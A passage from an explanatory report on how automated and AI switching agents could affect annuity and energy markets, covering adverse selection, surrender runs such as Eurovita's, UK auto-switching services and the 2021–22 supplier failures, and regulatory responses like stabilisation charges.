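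Atal and colleagues conclude that the right to take reserves elsewhere gave customers more bargaining power, and that the insurer offered some of them better terms to keep them. The study has no comparison group, so something else could have caused part of the jump, but the timing of the jump fits the six-month window well. Agents could make such bargaining routine by getting a rival's offer every year and showing it to the current insurer.

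Standard transfers would be more dangerous if agents used them to move people. In the two-period contract that charges $3,000 first, the insurer holds $2,000 per customer after paying the first period's claims. Suppose anyone who leaves may take that $2,000. A healthy woman can buy the same cover elsewhere for $1,000, so her agent moves her and she keeps the money. The insurer has only $2,000 left for a customer who fell ill and needs $4,000. If payments depended on health, the healthy woman would take nothing and the sick customer would take $4,000.

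## Annuities: selection at purchase and surrender afterwards

"Annuity" can mean two different products. A *life annuity* pays an income until the buyer dies, and once the income has started, she normally can't cancel the contract or move it to another company. A *deferred annuity* works more like a savings account with an insurer. The customer's money earns interest for some years, and she can *surrender* the contract early by taking the money out, usually minus a charge. A switching agent can help with a life annuity only when its user buys one, but it can compare a deferred annuity with the market every day.

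### Selection where nobody can switch

Healthy customers cost life annuity insurers more because they tend to live longer and so collect more payments. Customers cannot leave after buying, so any sorting by risk has to happen at the sale.

*Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Finkelstein and Poterba, 2004) examined 42,054 life annuities that one large UK insurer sold between 1981 and 1998. The law then required most of the buyers to turn much of their tax-favoured pension savings into an annuity, but they could choose which kind. The insurer set its prices by age and sex alone, so it offered a smoker and a non-smoker of the same age and sex the same prices.

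An escalating annuity suits people who expect to live long. Its payments start low and rise by a fixed percentage each year, so it pays off only for someone who is still alive in the later years. A guarantee suits people who expect to die early, because the insurer keeps paying the buyer's heirs until, say, the tenth year if she dies before then.

The type of annuity people chose largely matched how long they went on to live. Among people who were required to buy an annuity and had done so by 1993, about 11% died within five years. Those who chose an escalating annuity were 7.2 percentage points less likely to die in that time than similar people who chose a level one, a larger gap than the 4.4 points between men and women. People with ten-year guarantees died sooner than people with none. But people who bought larger annuities lived hardly any longer, so looking only at the amount of cover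 would have shown almost no selection.

Prices reflected these differences. For someone of average life expectancy, an inflation-linked annuity returned about ten pence less per pound of premium than a level one.

Other explanations are possible. The steady income from an annuity might lengthen its owner's life, but Fajnzylber and Willington found no significant effect of this kind in Chile over periods of up to fifteen years. Alternatively, people who want to leave money to their children may choose guarantees and also happen to die younger. In that case, the insurer's costs would be the same even if no buyer had considered their own life expectancy.

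Selection is stronger where people can also decide not to buy. Earlier studies that Finkelstein and Poterba cite found that a typical person could expect to get back only 80% to 85% of the price of a voluntary annuity. About half of the shortfall arose because annuity buyers live longer than average. This effect was about half as large in the UK's compulsory market.

The sorting seems to have done only modest harm. *Optimal Mandates and the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information* (Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf, 2010) modelled how UK buyers chose the length of their guarantee. An earlier version, *The Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information*, put the loss from selection at about 2% of annual premiums, compared with a market where insurers know as much as their customers. The loss could arise, for example, when a healthy woman without heirs takes a guarantee she has no use for because it comes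 with better terms. Einav and colleagues estimated that requiring everyone to take the longest guarantee could remove the loss, but that requiring any other length would do harm.

### Shopping around and annuities priced by health

An agent could still change the pool at the point of sale by finding a better price for people in poor health. An *enhanced annuity* pays a higher income to someone whose health or habits suggest a shorter life. According to Finkelstein and Poterba, no rule had stopped UK insurers from pricing this way, but the largest, Prudential, did not start doing so for compulsory annuities until two years after the study's data end.

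Suppose half of a group of 65-year-olds are in poor health and will live another 10 years on average, while the other half will live another 20. Each has £100,000 to spend on an annuity. Ignoring interest and costs, an insurer that can't tell them apart expects to pay for 15 years on average and offers everyone £6,667 a year. An insurer that checks their health can offer £10,000 a year to those in poor health.

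| Share of those in poor health who buy an enhanced annuity | Yearly income from an enhanced annuity | Yearly income from a standard annuity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | £6,667 |
| Half | £10,000 | £6,000 |
| All | £10,000 | £5,000 |

The second row is the worst one for people in poor health who don't shop around. A man with heart failure who accepts his pension company's first offer gets £6,000, which is £667 less than if nobody had shopped around and £4,000 less than the £10,000 he would get with an agent. The healthy end up with £5,000, the amount their own life expectancy justifies.

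If everyone has to buy an annuity, pricing by health only moves money from the healthy to the sick. If buying is voluntary, it can also bring people in, because someone in poor health who would refuse £6,667 a year for life may well accept £10,000. Something like this may have happened in the UK after a tax change in 1956 made annuities cheaper. *Adverse selection in the UK annuity market and the 1956 Finance Act* found some evidence that people with shorter lives joined the market. The change also encouraged insurers to develop products that let these people show they were likely to die sooner, which split a single pool into several.

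An annuity market can do well when offers are easy to compare, as in Chile. Retirees there shop on a government-run exchange that makes offers easier to find and lets insurers tailor prices closely to each person. *Competition, Asymmetric Information, and the Annuity Puzzle* (Illanes and Padi, 2018) reports that more than 60% of eligible retirees choose to buy an annuity.

The exchange may be only part of the explanation, because Chile also limits how fast retirees without annuities can draw down their savings, which makes an annuity look better by comparison. *Retirement Policy and Annuity Market Equilibria* simulates a reform that removes those limits and requires people to put part of their savings into an annuity. The private market then partly unravels, but retirees still gain, on average, the equivalent of an extra $4,000 in pension savings, presumably because many of them value access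 to their money.

### Britain's abandoned resale market

In 2015 the UK government announced a plan to let people who had bought a life annuity sell their future income to a company for a lump sum. It dropped the plan in October 2016, after the Treasury concluded that it couldn't both attract enough buyers for a competitive market and protect pensioners properly, and that many sellers would get poor value.

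Adverse selection would have made it harder to attract buyers. Suppose two people each have an annuity that pays £5,000 a year. One expects to live another 15 years and the other only 5, so, ignoring interest, their annuities are worth £75,000 and £25,000. A company that can't tell them apart can offer at most £50,000. The healthier owner turns this down and the other accepts, so the company pays £50,000 for an annuity worth £25,000. It could ask for a medical examination, but on a small annuity the cost would take up much of the price.

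Such sales needn't have harmed the pool. If an outside company buys the annuity, the insurer's costs don't change, because it keeps paying for as long as the original customer lives. But if insurers bought annuities back at a standard price, people who expected to die soon would take the cash, leaving the insurer with the customers who live longest. An agent could use its user's latest medical scan to judge which group she was in.

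### When it pays to surrender

Deferred annuities already let customers leave. Suppose a woman has $100,000 in one that pays 3% a year for five more years. If she stays, she will have $115,927. New contracts now pay 5%. If she surrenders, she pays a 6% charge and invests the remaining $94,000, which grows to $119,970, so her agent moves her. With a 10% charge, she would start again with $90,000 and end up with $114,865, so the agent leaves her money where it is. In general, surrendering pays if

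(1 − charge) × (1 + new rate)^years > (1 + old rate)^years

At these interest rates, a charge of about 9.2% is just enough to keep her. But if a rival insurer adds a 2% bonus to her $90,000, she ends up with $117,163, and the agent moves her unless the new contract's own surrender charge deters it.

Surrender charges usually fall over time, and many people wait until they disappear. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute and LIMRA's *2023-2024 Fixed-Rate Deferred Annuity Surrender Study* (2026) used records from 24 US insurers with about 65% of sales. Customers surrendered over 567,000 contracts, or about 12% of those in force each year. Few left while a charge applied, and the surrender rate peaked in the year the charge ended. InsuranceNewsNet's *Annuities and surrender activity subject of LIMRA/SOA study* quotes LIMRA actuary Maureen Shaughnessy describing the same pattern in an earlier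 study as a "huge shock surrender".

In the year the surrender charge ended, many customers left even if their contract paid nearly as much as new ones. In later years, surrenders depended much more on the gap between the contract's rate and the rate on new contracts. The customers who remain include people who could leave for free and earn more elsewhere. A switching agent would have moved them as soon as the charge ended.

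Agents would also be better than people at recognising which contracts to keep. Once the surrender charge had ended, people with higher guaranteed minimum rates were generally less likely to surrender. If every customer had an agent, all would keep a 3% contract when new ones paid 1% and leave when new ones paid 5%, and the insurer would lose money in both cases. Customers' inertia now limits these losses, which may let insurers offer better rates at the start, much as forgotten premium payments lower the price of life insurance.

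### Why it matters when people leave together

When interest rates rise, the market price of existing bonds falls, because buyers can get new ones that pay more. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers like the woman with the 3% contract, and has bought bonds that will pay exactly what it owes them in five years. If new bonds pay 5%, the insurer can sell the bonds behind each contract for only $90,832. A customer who leaves and pays a 6% surrender charge takes $94,000, so the insurer loses $3,168 on that contract.

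If the insurer also has $2 million of its own capital, it can cover the losses on 631 departures. If all 1,000 customers ask for their money at once, it can pay 987 of them in full before it runs out. If it has to sell its bonds in a hurry and gets 2% less for them, it can pay only 968. The bonds would pay everyone in full if everyone waited, but a customer who expects the others to leave has good reason to leave first.

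Agents could set off such a rush because these customers all have the same contract. With a 6% charge and five years left, they would all gain by leaving once new contracts offer more than about 4.3%. Mills reported a similar worry about bank deposits.

So far, policyholders have reacted weakly to interest rates. Kubitza, Grochola and Gründl studied all German life insurers since 1996, whose savings contracts guarantee the amount a customer gets on surrender. When interest rates rose by one percentage point, the share of contracts surrendered rose by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

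Surrenders could still matter for bond markets. Kubitza and colleagues simulated a long period in which interest rates rose by a quarter of a percentage point each year. Insurers had to sell almost 2% of their assets annually because of the extra surrenders, on top of the almost 1% they would have sold anyway. After ten years, the extra sales lowered prices by about 0.4%. In the most extreme case, European insurers sell assets to cover all €362 billion of the surrenders they paid in 2019, and prices fall by 3.6%.

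Agents could make such sales larger and more sudden if they reacted more strongly than people do. But if they moved customers to another insurer's annuity, that insurer would probably buy bonds with the money. In the first half of 2024, the value of annuities that Americans surrendered rose by 19% from a year earlier while premiums grew by 21%, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported in Retirement Income Journal's *Honorable Mention*. Switching between insurers is therefore mainly a danger to the insurer that loses customers, whereas a move into bank deposits takes money from insurers as a whole.

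### Eurovita

Italy came close to a run in 2023. Eurovita, a life insurer owned by the private equity firm Cinven, had been short of capital for years. The IMF, in a review for its 2026 assessment of Italy, reports that Eurovita and its holding company approved dividends of about €100 million each in 2018 without giving the insurance supervisor, IVASS, the required notice. In a 2021 stress test, Eurovita's capital fell to 9% of the required amount, the worst result of any participant. In September 2022 Eurovita calculated that it needed €642 million to reach the target IVASS had set, but Cinven didn't provide the money.

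IVASS, Italy's insurance regulator, put an administrator in charge of Eurovita on January 31, 2023, and the administrator soon reported a surge of surrender requests. Paying them would have meant selling assets at a loss. On February 6, IVASS suspended surrenders to avoid what the administrator called "unchecked outflows" (Reuters, *Italian insurer regulator halts redemptions at Cinven-owned Eurovita*, 2023). It extended the freeze twice, until the end of October.

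By then five large insurers had set up a new company, Cronos Vita, to take over Eurovita's contracts, and banks had agreed to lend it money to pay for surrenders. Customers asked to withdraw about €1.7 billion in the first month, or 12.2% of reserves, according to Business24's *Alla luce delle cifre aggiornate, riporta Radiocor, la messa in sicurezza* (2023). That was manageable, and some of these customers had probably needed the money for months. No customer lost money, though the IMF notes that this depended on other firms being strong enough to step in.

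Eurovita was already weak before interest rates rose, and the rise made it weaker. But surrenders increased across the Italian market, peaking at about 90% of life insurance premiums. IVASS's *Considerazioni del Presidente* (2024) attributes this to contracts that combined guaranteed returns with the right to surrender without penalty.

Surrenders rose most at companies that sold through banks and financial advisers. In 2023, contracts worth more than €500,000 made up 1% of those surrendered but 29% of the money. The IMF found that owners of these large contracts were more sensitive to returns elsewhere. Wealthy customers have more to gain from monitoring returns and can afford advice. An agent could monitor returns just as closely for a customer with €20,000, so owners of small contracts might start to surrender them in the same way.

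The pressure has since eased. Angelini (2026), in *Considerazioni del Presidente*, put surrenders at 67% of premiums in 2025. The pressure was milder in France to begin with. ACPR, the French supervisor, reported that surrenders there rose by 16% in 2023 and that contracts customers can cash in had a net outflow of just €2.3 billion. Its report *The life insurance market in 2023* (2024) called the rise in surrender rates "subdued". The *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2026) from IAIS, the international association of insurance supervisors, found that large insurers' liquidity was stable in 2025 but listed more surrenders among the pressures they could face.

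### Whether charges and adjustments would hold agents back

*Embracing a future of AI-fluent policyholders* (2026), by the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, considers a customer with a fixed-rate annuity who is still within the surrender-charge period. Even when a rival offers enough to make up for the charge, the effort of moving may keep her where she is. Milliman argues that AI removes much of this effort, which could erode profits that rely on inertia and expose insurers whose investments don't match their promises. It also warns of herd behaviour if everyone's software pursues only the highest return. This is an industry view without data on AI users, but the surrender example works as Milliman describes.

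As a remedy, Milliman suggests rewarding loyalty with status tiers, partner discounts and similar benefits. These might win over a policyholder, but her AI agent could work out what they are worth to her. A discount she never uses wouldn't make up for losing $4,000 in interest.

Responding to fears of a run, ACLI (2026), the trade body for US life insurers, argues that surrender charges, taxes and regulators' emergency powers deter mass withdrawals. Charges clearly do deter people, since few leave while they apply. But that deterrent has weakened for variable annuities, whose value depends on investments. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Milliman*, surrenders of these annuities have risen since 2022 even while charges applied. The tax deterrent is also weaker than it seems, because US law generally lets people exchange one annuity directly for another without paying tax at that point.

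A *market-value adjustment* deals with rising interest rates more precisely than a fixed charge. It lowers the surrender payment when rates rise and increases it when they fall. In the five-year example, a full adjustment pays the woman $90,832, the price of the bonds behind her contract. At 5%, that grows to exactly $115,927, so she gains nothing by leaving and the insurer loses nothing. Kubitza and colleagues favour such adjustments over higher charges, which also penalize people who need their money when there is no danger of a run. In their simulation, adjustments reduced the largest fall in bond prices by about a quarter. The example might suggest a larger reduction, but some people surrender for reasons unrelated to interest rates.

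An adjustment doesn't protect an insurer that pays less than its rivals. If the insurer's adjustment assumes a market rate of 5% and another company offers 5.5%, the woman's $90,832 grows to $118,714 there, so her agent moves her.

Neither tool stops customers from leaving if they doubt that the insurer will survive. With the 10% charge, leaving costs the woman $1,062 by the end of the five years. If the insurer's failure would cost her a fifth of her savings, she should leave once the chance of failure exceeds about 4.6%. With a full adjustment and no other charge, leaving costs her nothing, so even a slight doubt is reason enough to go. A guarantee scheme that covered her losses would remove most of this reason to leave. The IMF recommends that Italy require all life insurers selling there to join its scheme.

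The adjustment would at least keep early leavers from taking money that belongs to those who stay, as long as the insurer can sell its assets at a fair price. That is less certain for insurers that hold many private loans, which are hard to sell quickly, and US insurers have been buying more of them. They have also borrowed a record $177.9 billion from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a government-backed group of lenders, according to Insurance Business' *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned that relying more on this borrowing could leave insurers with less flexibility in a crisis.

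Regulators can also stop surrenders, as IVASS did, but Kubitza and colleagues point out that customers who expect a freeze may rush to leave before it starts. Agents that follow the news would probably be the fastest to leave. A freeze also isn't always available. *Court denies surrender freeze at Atlantic Coast Life* (Cueto, December 1, 2026) reported that a court had refused to freeze surrenders at the American annuity insurer while a bid to buy the company was pending.

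Stress tests are another safeguard, and ACLI notes that large US insurers have to model mass surrenders every year. It is hard to decide how many customers to assume will leave. In 2023 IVASS asked 18 vulnerable insurers to test the effect of losing 15% or 20% of their customers, then made ten insurers and one group strengthen their capital. Those rates may be too low for an insurer whose customers mostly use the same agent. Insurers can add market-value adjustments to new contracts, but can't impose them on customers who already have a guaranteed surrender value.

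## Energy: automatic switching and suppliers' advance purchases

Software has been switching British households between energy suppliers since the mid-2010s, which makes household energy the closest precedent for AI switching agents. Energy is easier to compare than insurance, because gas and electricity are the same whoever sells them. Suppliers can lose money when customers leave, because they often buy energy in advance.

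### What the auto-switching services did

Flipper, the first of these automatic switching services, started in 2015, according to Bristol24/7's *Flipper* (2019). It charged £25 a year, checked the market every quarter, and switched customers whenever they would save at least £50 after exit fees (Kubiak, *Pay upfront energy switching site Flipper enters administration*, 2017).

GoCompare, a price comparison site, launched a rival called Weflip in October 2018. A customer entered her address, tariff, usage and payment method once, and chose her first deal herself. The software then checked prices daily and chose later deals for her, using the same £50 threshold. Other services asked for a little more consent. Switchcraft emails a customer 14 days before switching her and goes ahead unless she objects, according to the terms in its *We've helped people save millions on their bills*.

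Flipper's income came from its members' fees, and it had no commercial ties to suppliers. Most of its rivals were free to customers and took commission from suppliers, which narrowed the choice of tariffs. Ingrams (2020), in *Is energy auto-switching right for you?*, compared the offers of three such services with the whole market for three typical customers. For a medium user in South Wales, at least 18 tariffs were cheaper than anything the three offered. For a low user in the north-west, one service recommended a tariff that cost £216 a year more than the cheapest. Several services said they also took customer service into account, so price alone doesn't show how good their choices were. Ingrams also writes for Which?, a consumer organisation with its own comparison site.

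The services grew quickly from a small base. By 2020, 5% of households had signed up to one and 39% had heard of them, according to *Third-party intermediaries in the retail energy market* (2021) by BEIS, then the government's energy department. The largest, Look After My Bills, had around 200,000 members in early 2020. It later absorbed Weflip and claimed more than half a million members in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

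Automatic switching services didn't switch people very often. By February 2019 Flipper had made about 35,000 switches for 25,000 households, or about 1.4 each. Weflip expected to switch its customers once or twice a year, and Look After My Bills waited until no exit fee applied. Although the services monitored tariffs constantly, a £50 savings threshold and a few exit fees were enough to keep switching infrequent.

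### Ofgem's letters

Most households never joined such a service. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, tried another way to reach people who stayed on expensive default tariffs. Between early 2018 and spring 2019, it ran five randomized trials with three suppliers (Ofgem, 2019). Every participant had been on a default tariff with the same supplier for at least three years.

The treatment consisted of three letters over seven weeks. The first told customers that the comparison service energyhelpline would receive their usage and tariff details unless they objected. The second showed how much they would save on an exclusive tariff that energyhelpline had negotiated, and the third reminded them of the deadline. To switch, customers only had to phone or go online and give their name and postcode.

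In Ofgem's first collective switching trial, 22.4% of about 50,000 customers who got letters switched, compared with 2.6% of the control group. These early findings, reproduced in *Ofgem’s collective switching trial and possible application in New Zealand* (Littlechild, 2019), also include an average saving of about £300 a year. A typical bill was then a little over £1,000.

| Trial and letters | Participants in the trial | Switched after letters | Switched in control group |
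|---|---|---|---|
| First, letters from the customer's supplier | 55,000 | 26.9% | 2.6% |
| First, letters from Ofgem | 55,000 | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Second, with an exclusive tariff | 105,000 | 24% | 3.5% |
| Second, without one | 105,000 | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| Third, with an exclusive tariff | 105,000 | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Third, without one | 105,000 | 24.5% | 4.5% |
| New letters to people who ignored the first trial's | 5,140 | 14% | 2% |
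| Exclusive tariff from a small or medium supplier | 2,750 | 19% | 4% |

The exclusive tariff usually wasn't the cheapest on the market, yet about 70% of those who switched in the second and third trials took it. When it came from a less familiar company, only 26% did. Customers seem to have wanted an easy switch to a name they recognised more than the largest saving, whereas software that ranks by price would choose the cheapest tariff.

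Ofgem counted requests to switch, including moves to another tariff with the same supplier, and didn't check whether they went through. The savings are projections. The first trial coincided with widely reported price rises. In the second, the supplier sent energyhelpline the wrong usage data for 19,276 customers, so Ofgem had to exclude them, and a new cap on default tariffs changed the savings halfway through. These limitations could not plausibly explain a repeated gap of 20 percentage points.

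All five trials still relied on letters and required people to decide to switch, and at least 70% of recipients did nothing. An arrangement in Ohio is closer to a switching agent with a standing mandate. Towns there can vote to negotiate an energy deal for all their residents, who get it automatically unless they opt out. Littlechild reports that more than 90% typically accept. The offers and the people differ from those in the trials, but the contrast suggests that take-up depends far more on whether switching requires a decision than on the wording of the letter.

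### Littlechild's objections

In a paper funded by a New Zealand supplier, Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, doubted that Ofgem's trials should become a permanent policy. Some of his objections concerned cost and scale. An earlier government scheme had spent £5 million on group switching, and the 21,641 households that switched expected to save less than £3 million in the first year. Energyhelpline couldn't handle more than 100,000 customers at a time, so with four rounds a year it would have taken 25 years to reach the ten million households that regulators considered disengaged. Most of those households would then ignore the letters, and others would drift back to default tariffs and need another letter. Switching agents largely avoid these problems because software needs no call centre and can keep switching a customer after the first time.

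The objection about prices applies more strongly to agents. Many suppliers covered their overheads from default tariffs and offered cheap fixed deals to attract customers who would later roll onto those tariffs. If customers stop rolling over, these deals become less worthwhile for suppliers. Littlechild expected suppliers to either raise default tariffs or withdraw some discounts, much as home insurers did after the ban on price walking.

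Littlechild also asked who would make sure the new supplier was any good. In May 2017, some customers in an earlier Ofgem trial received letters offering them a tariff from Extra Energy. Ofgem was investigating the company, which had recently had the highest complaints ratio on record. Extra Energy went out of business in November 2018 with more than 100,000 customers.

The energy supplier Npower went to court to avoid taking part in the second switching trial, but lost. The trial was likely to reduce its revenue by about £30 million. That figure overstates the harm, because a supplier avoids the cost of providing energy to customers who leave, except for energy it has already bought for them.

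### What a supplier loses when a customer leaves

Suppose a supplier promises a household a fixed price for the coming year and pays £100 per MWh for the 3 MWh of electricity the household will need. The wholesale price then falls to £60 per MWh, and the household leaves for a cheaper deal. The supplier paid £300 for the electricity and has to resell it for £180, so it loses £120.

If the price had risen to £140 instead, the household would have stayed. The supplier's early purchase would have saved £120, but the saving would have gone to the household because its price was fixed. A fixed tariff with no exit fee therefore gives customers the option to keep the deal if prices rise and drop it if they fall. Most people don't use this option well, but an agent that checks prices daily would use it every time.

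Suppose the market price is equally likely to end up at £60 or £140. If no customers leave, the supplier can break even by charging £100. If half leave whenever the market price falls to £60, it has to charge about £113. If all of them leave, it has to charge £140, so customers pay the market price in either case and the tariff gives them no protection. The long-term health contracts had the same problem. An exit fee of £120 would bring the supplier's break-even price back to £100.

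### Why suppliers failed in 2021 and 2022

From July 2021 to May 2022, 29 British suppliers failed. They had nearly four million household customers, or about one household in seven. The largest, Bulb, went into government-funded special administration. The National Audit Office estimated that the other 28 failures would cost customers £2.7 billion, or about £94 per household.

Wholesale prices were rising, so unlike in the example, a supplier that hadn't bought energy in advance lost money when customers stayed. If it had promised each customer 3 MWh at £100 per MWh and then had to pay £250 per MWh, it lost £450 on each one who didn't leave. Few people left, because there were no cheaper deals. Most households whose fixed deals ended went onto default tariffs, which the price cap held below the current cost of energy. Even a careful supplier then had to buy expensive energy for customers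 it hadn't expected to have.

Thin capital and a lack of hedges (advance purchases at a fixed price) explain far more. The consultancy Oxera, in a review that Ofgem commissioned, found that suppliers could enter the market and grow large with very little of their own money at risk. Many funded themselves partly with customers' credit balances. The owners of such a company could undercut rivals and keep the profit if wholesale prices fell, but walk away and leave much of the bill to everyone else if prices rose sharply.

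Switching helped these companies grow. When prices are falling, a supplier that buys late can charge less than one that bought a year ahead, so it ranks near the top of a price comparison. About a dozen small suppliers had already failed in the year before Littlechild wrote. Flipper's record also suggests that switching helped such suppliers grow. Flipper said it avoided substandard suppliers, yet 18,000 of its customers had been with companies that failed, according to Utility Week's *Autoswitching service ceases trading*. It had about 30,000 customers in early 2020, so this may have been more than half. Many of these people would probably have found the same deals themselves, and with 5% of households signed up, auto-switching can't have accounted for more than a small part of the suppliers' growth.

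Customers had little reason to be careful about which supplier they chose. When a supplier fails, Ofgem appoints another to take over, the power stays on and households keep their credit balances. The 15,000 households with Tomato Energy, which failed in November 2025, moved to British Gas on these terms, according to Ofgem (2025). An agent that saves its user £100 by choosing a fragile supplier leaves her better off, even if the supplier's failure later costs every household in the country a few pounds.

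The crisis also left the switching services without a purpose for a while. Flipper closed in September 2021, saying that it could no longer offer what it had promised. Compare the Market, Uswitch and GoCompare stopped comparing energy deals. The consumer site MoneySavingExpert eventually relaunched its comparison tool without the alerts that used to tell people when they could save, according to its *Cheap Energy Club is back*.

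### The stabilisation charge and other rules against sudden departures

Once suppliers had bought expensive energy for millions of customers on default tariffs, Ofgem began to worry that wholesale prices might fall quickly. Customers can leave default tariffs without a fee, so they could switch to cheaper new deals and leave the surviving suppliers with the expensive energy.

In April 2022 Ofgem introduced the market stabilisation charge, which a supplier had to pay to a new customer's old supplier if wholesale prices had fallen far enough. At first the charge applied when prices were more than 30% below the level built into the price cap, and covered 75% of the fall beyond that point. Later that year Ofgem lowered the threshold to 10% and raised the share covered to 85%. In the example, where the price falls from £100 to £60, the original charge is £7.50 per MWh, or £22.50 for the household.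 The revised charge is £76.50 for the household, almost two-thirds of the old supplier's loss.

The charge also deters switching by agents. If the new supplier passes on the £76.50, the most the household can save drops from £120 to £43.50, and neither Flipper nor Weflip would have switched it. Like the market-value adjustment on an annuity, the charge rises and falls with the loss it is meant to cover, so people can still switch freely when prices are steady. The drawback is that it weakens price competition just when prices are falling.

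At the same time Ofgem banned acquisition-only tariffs, which are deals that suppliers offer only to new customers. Suppose a supplier with a million customers wants to attract 50,000 more with a discount of £100. Without the ban, this costs £5 million a year. With it, the supplier may also have to give the discount to, say, 300,000 existing customers who ask, at a cost of another £30 million, so it will probably offer a smaller discount. Because existing customers have to ask for the deal, this ban mostly helps people who pay attention or have an agent that does, whereas the insurance ban lowers a customer's renewal price automatically.

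It is hard to say how well the two rules worked, because switching would have been rare even without them. For much of their first year there were few deals to switch to, and from October 2022 government support held down household bills. Ofgem let the charge lapse in March 2024 and kept the tariff ban for longer.

It has also dealt with thin capital more directly, by giving suppliers a target, since the end of March 2025, of £115 in capital for each customer who takes both gas and electricity. That would nearly cover the £120 loss in the example. But a typical home with gas uses four or five times as much energy as the example assumes, so if many customers left after a steep fall in prices, the losses could still use up the capital.

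### Minimum stays in the United States

Some American states let households buy electricity from competing suppliers or take a default service from the local utility. If the default price stays the same all year while market prices change with the seasons, households can save money by switching between the two.

In a hypothetical market, electricity costs the utility 16 cents per kWh in the four summer months and 7 cents in the other eight, and the utility charges its average cost of 10 cents all year. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month pays $1,200 a year if it stays with the utility. If it takes the utility's default service only in summer and buys at the market price for the rest of the year, it pays $960. The utility loses $240 and has to recover it from customers who stay all year. Someone who joins a gold health plan only for the two months around an operation shifts costs in much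 the same way, except that everyone knows in advance when the expensive summer months will come.

Ohio utilities responded with a minimum stay, under which a household that returned during the summer could have to remain until the following April. Illinois utilities have required households that came back and didn't soon pick another supplier to stay for 12 months. Such rules remove most of the gain from seasonal switching, but they also hold households that returned for other reasons, such as a supplier that went bust or overcharged them. No study seems to have measured how these rules affected default prices. A utility can also remove the incentive to switch seasonally by charging more in summer and less in winter, in line with its costs, which makes a minimum stay unnecessary.

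### Choosing a tariff that suits one's habits

The same idea applies within a single day. Electricity costs more in the early evening, when many people are cooking, than at three in the morning. A time-of-use tariff passes this difference on to customers. Under a flat tariff, the price is the same at all hours, so people who use little at peak times help to pay for those who use a lot.

In a simple example, two households each use 3,000 kWh a year. Power costs the supplier 40p per kWh at peak times and 20p otherwise. The first household uses 500 kWh at peak times and costs £700 to supply, and the second uses 1,000 and costs £800. On a flat tariff of 25p, each pays £750. If the supplier also offers a time-of-use tariff at cost, the first household can save £50 a year by switching to it, without changing how it uses power. Once it leaves, the flat tariff has to rise to about 26.7p to cover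 the second household's £800.

This looks like the unravelling of the top-up policy, but less is lost. The second household can now save £60 by moving 300 kWh of washing and charging to the night, which reduces the power the supplier needs at expensive times by the same amount. A cancer patient can't choose when to need treatment. Some households can't move their electricity use either, such as a family with medical equipment that runs all evening, and for them a flat tariff is a kind of insurance. If the first household doesn't change its habits, its saving is a transfer from households that can't change theirs.

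Many people who would save money on a smart tariff haven't switched to one. The use of these tariffs, which include time-of-use tariffs, is growing by about 70% a year, according to Which?'s *response to Ofgem’s Call for Input on the Third-Party Intermediaries market review* (2026). But many owners of electric cars don't know that the tariffs exist, and others find them too hard to compare. Comparison sites have been of little help. One of the companies that Which? works with found that suppliers pay no commission even for moving an electric car owner to such a tariff, and there is no standard format for the prices. An AI agent with access to a household's smart meter could work out the household's costs under every tariff, and wouldn't need commission if the household paid for the agent. Agents would also speed up the sorting of households between tariffs, which could leave mostly heavy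 evening users on flat ones. Britain is moving to a system that charges suppliers for what each household uses in every half-hour, so a supplier left with only those users on its flat tariff would directly bear the higher cost of their evening electricity.

The government is considering making time-of-use tariffs the default for households whose heat pumps or similar equipment it helped pay for. When Sacramento's public utility tested time-of-use prices, about a fifth of the households it invited to try them accepted, but more than nine in ten of those it enrolled automatically stayed, although they could opt out. A default brings in people whose habits don't suit the tariff as well as those whose habits do, so there is less room for selection and more households have a reason to change when they use electricity.

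### Automatic switching since the crisis

Auto-switching came back on a smaller scale and with a worse reputation. Energy Live News' *Thousands on costly energy tariffs with auto switching* (2024) reports that the supplier Octopus told Ofgem such services might have moved as many as 20,000 customers that year to tariffs more expensive than those the same supplier offered directly. One deal cost £90 more. Some people had forgotten, or never knew, that they had signed up, and found out when they saw a new direct debit. Octopus has its own reasons to dislike companies that move its customers, but responses to a government consultation also suggested that some households each year still have their supplier changed without their consent and to their detriment, according to the UK government's *Regulating third-party intermediaries (TPIs) in the retail energy market* (2025).

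A customer can thus forget that she gave a service standing permission to switch her supplier. Treating silence as consent works well for customers who read their email, but badly for someone who signed up in 2019 and has since changed her address. Asking for permission again every year or two would fix most of this, but the service would lose some of the inattentive customers it helps most.

The UK government plans to have Ofgem regulate everyone who arranges energy contracts for customers, including auto-switchers. Firms would have to register, and Ofgem could fine them, order them to compensate customers or exclude them from the market. The plan now regulates the activity of arranging contracts, though an earlier draft treated AI as a separate category. An AI company whose assistant switched people's energy supplier would therefore presumably have to register like any other firm.

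These powers depend on the Energy Independence Bill. To prepare for them, Ofgem opened a review of the sector in June 2026 and expects to report in the winter of 2026–27 (*Third-Party Intermediaries market review*, 2026). Households in Britain can already let software choose their supplier while the rules for it are being prepared. In its response to the review, Which? asked for a free complaints service that every auto-switcher would have to join, because customers now often have no option short of going to court.

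### Which lessons carry over to insurance

The findings on how the switching services behaved probably apply best to insurance. Commission narrowed the range of deals they considered, and a modest savings threshold kept them from switching people constantly. Neither effect depends on what the contract is for. The take-up rates are a weaker guide, because a patient who changes health plan may lose her doctor, while a household that changes energy supplier keeps the same power. Fewer people would therefore let software decide, and more of those who did would object to a particular switch.

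The supplier failures are a warning for any insurance market with a guarantee scheme. An agent that looks only at price has no reason to avoid an insurer that charges too little to pay its future claims if the scheme protects customers when that insurer fails. An insurer's failure could also do more harm than an energy supplier's. A household whose energy supplier fails has a new one within days, at a capped price, but someone who bought life cover at 30 and is seriously ill at 50 may not find affordable cover if the insurer fails and nobody takes over the policy.

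A stabilisation charge would be easier to copy for annuities than for health insurance. An annuity insurer's loss when a customer leaves depends mostly on interest rates, just as an energy supplier's depends on wholesale prices, and both are easy to look up. When a member leaves a community-rated health plan, the plan loses the difference between her premium and her expected claims, which has no market price. Regulators would have to estimate that difference for each person, with the same errors that already affect risk adjustment.

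## Minimum terms and the alternatives

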